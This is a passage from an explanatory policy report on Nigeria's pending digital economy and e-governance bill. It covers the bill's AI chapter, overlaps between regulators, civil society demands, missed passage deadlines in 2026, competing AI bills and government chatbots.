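| India | At the time of the hearing, a ministry led on policy and bodies such as the central bank dealt with AI in their industries, with no general AI statute | Broadly, on the same condition |
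| EU | The AI Act sets binding rules across industries; member states choose national enforcers, and the European Commission supervises general-purpose models | Only in part |

The UK guidance that TechCabal cited names four digital regulators: Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. None of the three jurisdictions generally gives its telecoms regulator technical control over AI across the economy. An EU member state may choose its telecoms regulator as an enforcer, but the AI Act does not require this, and financial supervisors generally handle AI in the financial services they already regulate. The comparison supports a role for the NCC in telecoms and an equivalent one for the CBN in finance.

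ALTON also asked for a "National Digital Cooperation and Interoperability Framework" to coordinate NITDA, the NCC, the NDPC and the Office of the National Security Adviser. The 2025 text partly meets this request by requiring NITDA to work with sector regulators on AI sandboxes and consult them on technical standards for public-sector digital services. No similar duty applies when NITDA inspects, fines or suspends an AI agent.

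The association also objected that section 82 threatens regulators' independence. The section is narrower than some reports suggested. It lets the Minister give general policy directives only to NITDA, so the Minister could not use it to instruct the NCC. The concern about NITDA's own independence remains, although an order to drop a particular investigation would probably not count as a general directive.

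Finally, ALTON feared new certification and liability rules for trust service providers, companies that supply services such as secure digital signatures. It wanted these rules to apply mainly to public-sector platforms, according to *Telecom Operators Seek Institutional Independence, Collaboration On National Digital Bill* (Emmason, 2025). The 2025 text largely addresses this concern, since an operator needs NITDA's certification only if it offers certified trust services, not if it merely carries customers' data. It is hard to see why a telecoms licence should exempt an operator that sells digital signatures from a rule that binds its competitors.

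### Financial technology and the CBN

The day before the hearing, a column in BusinessDay (2025) predicted that NITDA would gain direct oversight of fintechs and reduce the CBN's influence over finance. It quoted a clause that would make the Act prevail over other laws on digital and electronic records. The bill's 2025 text has no such clause, and even if it did, a rule about records would not clearly put NITDA above the CBN on lending decisions.

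The column also overstated NITDA's reach. The 2025 text's rules on interoperability, the ability of different systems to exchange data, mainly concern public institutions. A fintech would come under NITDA's supervision if it used AI, offered certified trust services or supplied digital services to the government. That would still cover much of the industry, because AI is already common in credit scoring.

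The CBN has a good claim to be involved. If NITDA suspended a model that a bank used to approve most of its loans, the bank's income and customers could suffer immediately, and the CBN would have to deal with the consequences. NITDA has a good claim too, since a bank can be financially sound and still refuse loans unfairly. The two aims are compatible, but the 2025 text leaves the agencies to work out a procedure themselves. The bill could instead require NITDA to consult the CBN before suspending a licensed institution's model, except in emergencies.

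### What civil society groups asked for

Thirteen organisations asked the sponsors on 11 November to pause the bill and hold a roundtable with civil society, universities, companies and community representatives. In the letter, which Accountability Lab Nigeria published, they also asked for a clause reconciling the bill with existing laws and a formal way to resolve conflicts between regulators. Some of these groups had already contributed to the process before the hearing.

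The government answered that it had already consulted widely. The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy's *Public Hearing on National Digital Economy and e-Governance Bill 2025* describes presentations to stakeholders in all 36 states and the Federal Capital Territory since the bill's introduction. This is a substantial effort, but the account does not specify which version of the bill they saw. Anyone who commented on the July 2024 draft would have had almost nothing on AI to discuss. The case for more consultation was therefore strongest for Chapter Five, and the sponsors could have met the request with a few weeks' delay.

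A week later, *The Future of our Digital Landscape Must be Human-Centered* (2025), from Accountability Lab Nigeria, a member of the Data and Digital Rights coalition, repeated the criticisms. It cited lawyers' claims that more than 12,000 young people had reportedly sold other people's national identity and bank verification numbers to fintech firms. If true, this would be an alarming failure of data protection, but it would not show that Nigeria lacked a law against such sales. Better enforcement by the NDPC might help more than another statutory right.

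The letter and the separate analysis by DigiCivic, one of its signatories, contained detailed requests. The 2025 text meets many of them halfway:

| Request | What the 2025 text provides | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of algorithms used in public decisions | AI must be explainable, and agents must inform users and affected people; no public register | In part |
| Inclusion audits for AI in public services, loans, recruitment and welfare | Duties on fairness and accessibility; NITDA may require an audit | In part |
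| Annual transparency reports from NITDA | An annual report on AI compliance and effects, published by the Minister | In part |
| A defined role for the NDPC | AI agents must cooperate with the NDPC; no procedure for it and NITDA to work together | Mostly open |
| Human review of automated decisions | Human oversight and a way to contest decisions, alongside existing data protection rights | Largely |
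| Bias testing before public institutions buy AI | General duties to reduce discrimination; no specific procurement test | In part |
| Parliamentary review of important rules | Publication in the official gazette | Open |
| An independent AI commission | NITDA supervises AI | Open |

Disclosure is the request that most needs a clear definition. If a ministry refuses someone a grant, that person should be able to learn which information affected the decision and how to correct it. Publishing the full code might not help them, and could help dishonest applicants evade fraud checks. A public register listing each system's purpose, data sources, error rates and responsible official would be more useful. The 2025 text requires agents to keep records from which they could compile most of this information, but does not require them to publish those records.

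The annual report under section 69 does not have to include figures on NITDA's own inspections, suspensions and fines. Outsiders would need those figures to judge whether the agency was enforcing the rules consistently. NITDA could publish them voluntarily, but DigiCivic wanted it to be required to do so every year in an open data format.

NITDA and the NDPC could both investigate the same conduct. Adaramola expects NITDA to lead on AI while the NDPC remains actively involved. That seems a reasonable division, but the 2025 text does not require the agencies to share evidence or decide which should act first. The defined procedure DigiCivic requested would help companies as well as the people whose data they use.

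DigiCivic wanted an independent commission to monitor bias and the use of AI without answering to NITDA. This makes sense because public institutions would themselves be AI agents, but it would add another agency to a field where ALTON, the Network of Advocates for Digital Reporting and DigiCivic itself had all complained about overlap. An independent appeals panel for NITDA's decisions might give affected people and companies much of the same protection without creating another regulator.

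### The amendments lawmakers promised

Lawmakers were somewhat open to changing the bill but made few specific commitments. TechCabal reported that the final version might include amendments on cooperation between agencies and regulators' independence. Committee members told BusinessDay that they could clarify agencies' roles and protect the NCC's autonomy in core telecoms functions. Tijani assured participants that the government would consider their concerns.

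None of these reports gives the wording of an amendment. The offer on the NCC was the most concrete and would address part of ALTON's argument. Neither outlet reported a similar offer to define the roles of the CBN and the NDPC, or to require the audits and public disclosures that civil society groups wanted.

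## Missed dates, a further version and competing bills in 2026

In January 2026, several news outlets reported that the National Assembly would pass the bill by the end of March. TV360 Nigeria's *Nigeria Government Moves to Regulate Artificial Intelligence With New Bill* and Developing Telecoms' *Nigeria leading the way on AI regulation in Africa* both credited Bloomberg. *Nigeria set to introduce AI rules to rein in fast-growing digital platforms* (Poddar, 2026) and WeeTracker's *Nigeria Moves To Enforce Strict AI Rules Amid Adoption Challenges* (2026) gave the same deadline and very similar details on 13 January. The four reports probably come from one source, so their agreement is weak evidence that the details were right.

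Abdullahi, NITDA's director-general, argued that Nigeria should regulate AI before banks, public services and private companies all depend on it. He also told reporters that "you cannot be ahead of innovation" and that regulation should influence the market so that people build AI for good. These points are compatible because a regulator that can't predict every product can still require a lender to keep proper records from the day it starts using a model, which is much easier than reconstructing them years later.

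For credit scoring, though, it is already rather late to regulate AI before its use spreads, because many fintechs told the CBN that they used it for this purpose. Other industries have more time. WeeTracker put AI adoption in Nigeria at just 8.7%, mostly in large firms, so the first companies to face the new duties would generally be those best able to afford compliance.

### How the January reports differ from the 2025 text

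| Subject | January reports | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses | Finance, public administration, surveillance and automated decision-making | No list; NITDA creates risk classes with the Minister's approval |
| Impact assessments | Developers of high-risk systems file one every year | AI agents must assess impacts, and NITDA may demand an assessment; no yearly filing |
| Maximum fine | ₦10 million or 2% of annual revenue from Nigeria | The higher of the same two amounts |
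| Unsafe systems | Regulators may suspend or restrict them | NITDA may suspend activities that pose imminent or serious risks |
| Supervised trials | Available to start-ups and institutions | Sandboxes, with priority for start-ups and some other applicants |

The last three rows closely match the 2025 text, but the first two describe rules it does not contain. The only yearly AI report in that text is the one the Minister publishes under section 69.

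A later version could explain the difference, since Salisu said in July that lawmakers had amended the bill again in 2026. But he linked that amendment to events in December 2025, so the drafters would have had only a few weeks before the January reports. The reports might instead describe an unpublished draft from 2025. Techpoint Africa's claim that the bill names credit scoring as high-risk could come from the same draft. A reporter may also have merged the duty to assess impacts with the Minister's annual report. An unpublished draft seems slightly more likely, because the January reports specify what each filing would contain: risks, mitigation measures and the system's performance.

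The 2025 text does not require AI agents to register, so NITDA might not know which companies supply credit-scoring models to Nigerian lenders. A compulsory yearly filing would give it a list. NITDA would also have many documents to read, and the filings would do little for borrowers unless the agency had staff who could spot a misleading error rate.

### Salisu's account of the 2026 version

The March deadline passed without a final vote. That month, Benjamin Kalu, Deputy Speaker of the House of Representatives, was still promoting the bill as a historic opportunity for digital government. Biometric Update's *Nigerian Deputy Speaker touts DPI bill as ‘historic opportunity’* called progress slow and reported that the bill had completed only its first reading in the House.

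Salisu was more optimistic about the Senate. At an event in Abuja in June, he said the bill was in its third reading and would be ready for assent in "the next few weeks or months", according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Senate to pass digital economy bill for e-governance, amend cybercrime act*. In early July, he told an AI summit in Lagos that it would become law within weeks. ThisDay's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026) gives the fullest public description of the 2026 version, which Salisu said was 78 pages long.

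The passages he read aloud show that the bill still covered AI. One of its stated purposes was to regulate the development and responsible use of AI systems, and it still applied to "AI agents". allAfrica reported that he mentioned sandboxes, risk-based classifications and accountability mechanisms at the same summit. All three appear in some form in the 2025 text. The page count is weak evidence, because the same 84 sections could fill more or fewer pages in a different layout.

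Salisu's most important remark was that the bill sorts AI into "about four or five" categories with different requirements for deployment. The 2025 text has no such categories. If the 2026 version sets them in the Act, Parliament would make a major decision that the 2025 text leaves to NITDA and the Minister. The lender in the earlier example could then look up its credit-scoring model's category as soon as the Act took effect, without waiting for regulations. NITDA would also have less freedom to put a politically awkward system, such as a ministry's grant-scoring model, in a lenient category.

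But "about four or five" is a vague way to describe a fixed legal list, especially from the bill's sponsor. He may have meant classes that NITDA planned to create by regulation. Until lawmakers publish the wording, it would be unwise to assume that section 65 has changed.

Salisu's explanation for the 2026 amendment is also puzzling. He said the United Nations had "adopted some new activities" under its Convention against Cybercrime in December 2025, and that lawmakers had to bring the bill into line. But the General Assembly adopted the convention on 24 December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. He probably had the year wrong, although he could have meant a later decision under the convention.

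The convention mainly requires countries to criminalise conduct such as hacking and online fraud, and to help one another obtain electronic evidence. It could justify changes to the bill's rules on electronic records, but it does not require a system of AI risk classes. It is far more relevant to the Cybercrimes Act, which the Senate was amending at the same time. Ume-Ezeoke (2026) reported on 20 July, in *NASS Moves To Strengthen Nigeria’s Cyberspace Protection, Enhance Digital Capacity*, that Salisu's committee was preparing for a public hearing on the amendment bill. Salisu may have mixed up the histories of the two bills.

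### Where the bill stands

The bill had apparently not become law by early December 2026, and there were no reports that either chamber had held its final vote. Salisu had forecast a wait of a few weeks, but the Senate soon adjourned, from late July until September, as Ogundapo (2026) reported in *NASS Roundup*. allAfrica's *Nigeria's AI Ambitions Vs. the Regulatory Void* (2026), an analysis first published by African Arguments on 30 October, still described Nigeria as having no effective regulation of AI.

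Official records do not settle the question of the Senate vote. The National Assembly's page for the 2025 text marks every stage, including the first reading, as "Not Available". That page is clearly incomplete, because News Express' *Senate moves to legalise AI, E-Governance* (2025) reports that the Senate gave the bill its second reading on 8 July 2025 and sent it to Salisu's committee. The bill is also missing from the short list of recent Acts on the Assembly's home page, but the newest entries on that list date from May.

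If the House had still completed only the first reading, it would have to complete all its later stages even after the Senate passed the bill, and the two chambers might then have to reconcile their versions. The joint hearing of November 2025 may have covered much of the committee work, so the House could move quickly if its leaders wanted to. Salisu did not address these steps in his June and July statements.

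Between June 2023 and 23 April 2026, 1,033 bills received a first reading in the Senate and the Senate passed 106, according to National Assembly figures. The National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill has better prospects than the average bill because the ministry, the Deputy Speaker and both committee chairmen support it. The Senate also made time for related legislation, such as the fintech bill it passed in November.

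The effective deadline is June 2027, when the current Assembly's four-year term ends. General elections are due earlier that year and will take up much of lawmakers' attention. A new Assembly normally starts again with new bills, although the House's standing orders have allowed it to revive some bills that the previous Assembly passed. The government has already started over once, with a different bill, after Buhari left office without signing NITDA's earlier one. A Senate vote before June 2027 would therefore be useful even if the House ran out of time.

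A long delay would also hold up the parts of the bill that have little to do with AI. In the second-reading debate, Salisu, a sponsor of the bill, estimated that it could save the government up to ₦300 billion a year by reducing paperwork and inefficiency. Electronic signatures are useful even if the true saving is much smaller. If the AI chapter proved to be the main obstacle, lawmakers could pass the rules on electronic transactions first and deal with AI in a separate bill.

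### Competing AI bills

Parliament already has several separate AI bills. The first, in 2021, proposed an agency to regulate AI and robotics research but did not become law. Members of the House introduced two more in 2023, one on AI and robotics sciences and another to control the use of AI. A 2024 bill proposed a National Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Authority. In December 2024, Parliament combined the bills from 2021 to 2024 for a second reading, Adaramola reports. The 2021 bill belonged to the previous Assembly, so a member had presumably reintroduced it.

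The National Artificial Intelligence Commission (Establishment) Bill, which followed in 2025, would create a separate commission to oversee AI development. This conflicts with the plan to make NITDA the lead regulator. If both bills passed unchanged, the lender might have to satisfy two general AI regulators as well as the CBN, the NDPC and the FCCPC. A court could try to decide which AI law prevailed, but Parliament could avoid the problem by choosing one regulator beforehand.

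A commission could be more independent of the Minister than NITDA is, but only if its members had secure terms and its funding was reliable. It would also have to compete with NITDA for specialists. Nigeria could get some of that independence more cheaply by legally protecting NITDA's AI staff from ministerial interference.

The Nigeria Digital Sovereignty and Fair Data Compensation Bill, also from 2025, would give NITDA more power. It applies mainly to foreign digital companies that earn money from Nigerian users. They would have to store and process those users' data in Nigeria and get NITDA's approval for every transfer abroad. A foreign company that trained AI on Nigerian data would pay 2% of its annual revenue from Nigeria into an AI development fund. At least 30% of an AI company's research and development using Nigerian data would have to take place in Nigeria.

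The foreign developer of the credit-scoring model would probably find this bill much more burdensome than the 2025 text, which allows it to run the model on servers abroad. If it earned ₦100 million a year from Nigerian lenders and trained the model on their customers' data, its yearly contribution would be ₦2 million. Penalties would range from 10% of annual Nigerian turnover, or ₦10 million in this case, to ₦1 billion, ten times the developer's annual Nigerian revenue. A small supplier might leave the Nigerian market rather than accept these terms.

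Local servers would give NITDA leverage it currently lacks over foreign companies with no assets in Nigeria, but they would be an expensive way to get it. Requiring them to appoint a local representative would achieve much of the same result. In July 2026, Salisu's committee held a hearing on a related idea, a bill to make social media platforms open Nigerian offices. allAfrica reported that stakeholders strongly supported the bill, but a rule for social media platforms would not cover the developer of a credit-scoring model.

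The transfer rule would also create a new overlap with the data protection statute, which already lets companies send personal data abroad without a regulator's prior approval if, for example, the destination has adequate protection or the company has appropriate safeguards in place. Under the sovereignty bill, a transfer that complied with those rules would still be unlawful until NITDA approved it. Adaramola advises privacy professionals to obtain the extra approvals where they apply, which is sensible for a company but does not resolve the conflict between the bill and the statute.

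On 21 and 22 November 2025, less than two weeks after the public hearing, members of the Senate and House technology committees attended a retreat in Lagos with civil society groups. Paradigm Initiative published the retreat's communiqué as *Legislators’ Retreat on Strengthening Nigeria’s Digital Future through Rights-Based Legislation* (2025). It called on Parliament to consolidate all pending bills on digital rights, technology and AI, review them together and harmonise them "where possible and desirable". The two committees were to send formal reports to the leaders of both chambers.

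This would be a good way to choose between NITDA and a commission, and to decide whether NITDA or the NDPC should control data transfers. However, the communiqué set no deadline, chose no lead bill and does not bind either chamber. A full review of every digital bill could easily take longer than the current Assembly has left. Lawmakers could make faster progress by starting with the three 2025 proposals that give AI powers to NITDA or a new commission, because the most serious contradictions are there.

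The participants also agreed to make bills and committee reports easier to find online. Publishing the 2026 version would be an obvious first step, because companies and civil society groups can't usefully comment on four or five AI categories they haven't seen.

### Government use of AI in the meantime

Public institutions have continued to adopt AI while the bill is pending. In May 2026, the federal government launched GovGuide Nigeria, a voice and text assistant that helps people use government services in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. allAfrica's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (2026) reports that Publica AI built the assistant with the communications ministry, Meta and the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, which is part of NITDA.

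GovGuide is less risky than a system that decides who receives a grant, but wrong answers could still cost people money or make them miss a deadline. It might also work better in English than in a language such as Hausa. The 2025 text would require the responsible institutions to explain the assistant's limits, provide a contact and keep records for an audit. Existing law covers some of the risks, such as misuse of personal data. But the data protection statute's right to human intervention applies to automated decisions, so it would not normally help someone who received bad advice from a chatbot.

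The project also illustrates the conflict of interest that DigiCivic's proposed commission was meant to avoid. Under the 2025 text, NITDA would have to supervise an assistant that its centre helped to build and its parent ministry promotes. NITDA and the ministry could have an outside auditor test GovGuide's answers in all four languages and publish the error rates without waiting for the bill.

NITDA plans to use more AI itself. Its AI Transformation Roadmap proposes machine learning to process documents, generative AI to prepare first drafts of regulatory texts, and AI software agents to coordinate work between departments. Drafting with AI could save time, but if NITDA used it to write the rules on risk classes, public consultation would be more important.

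Passing the bill would not guarantee that people could use their rights. In its 2024 annual report, the NDPC found that many organisations seemed to ignore the existing requirement for human involvement in automated decisions, a practice it called "quite notorious in credit scoring", according to allAfrica. The commission also strongly suspected that many people had been refused benefits without learning the real reason. The NDPC could enforce the requirement for human involvement more firmly before Parliament votes.
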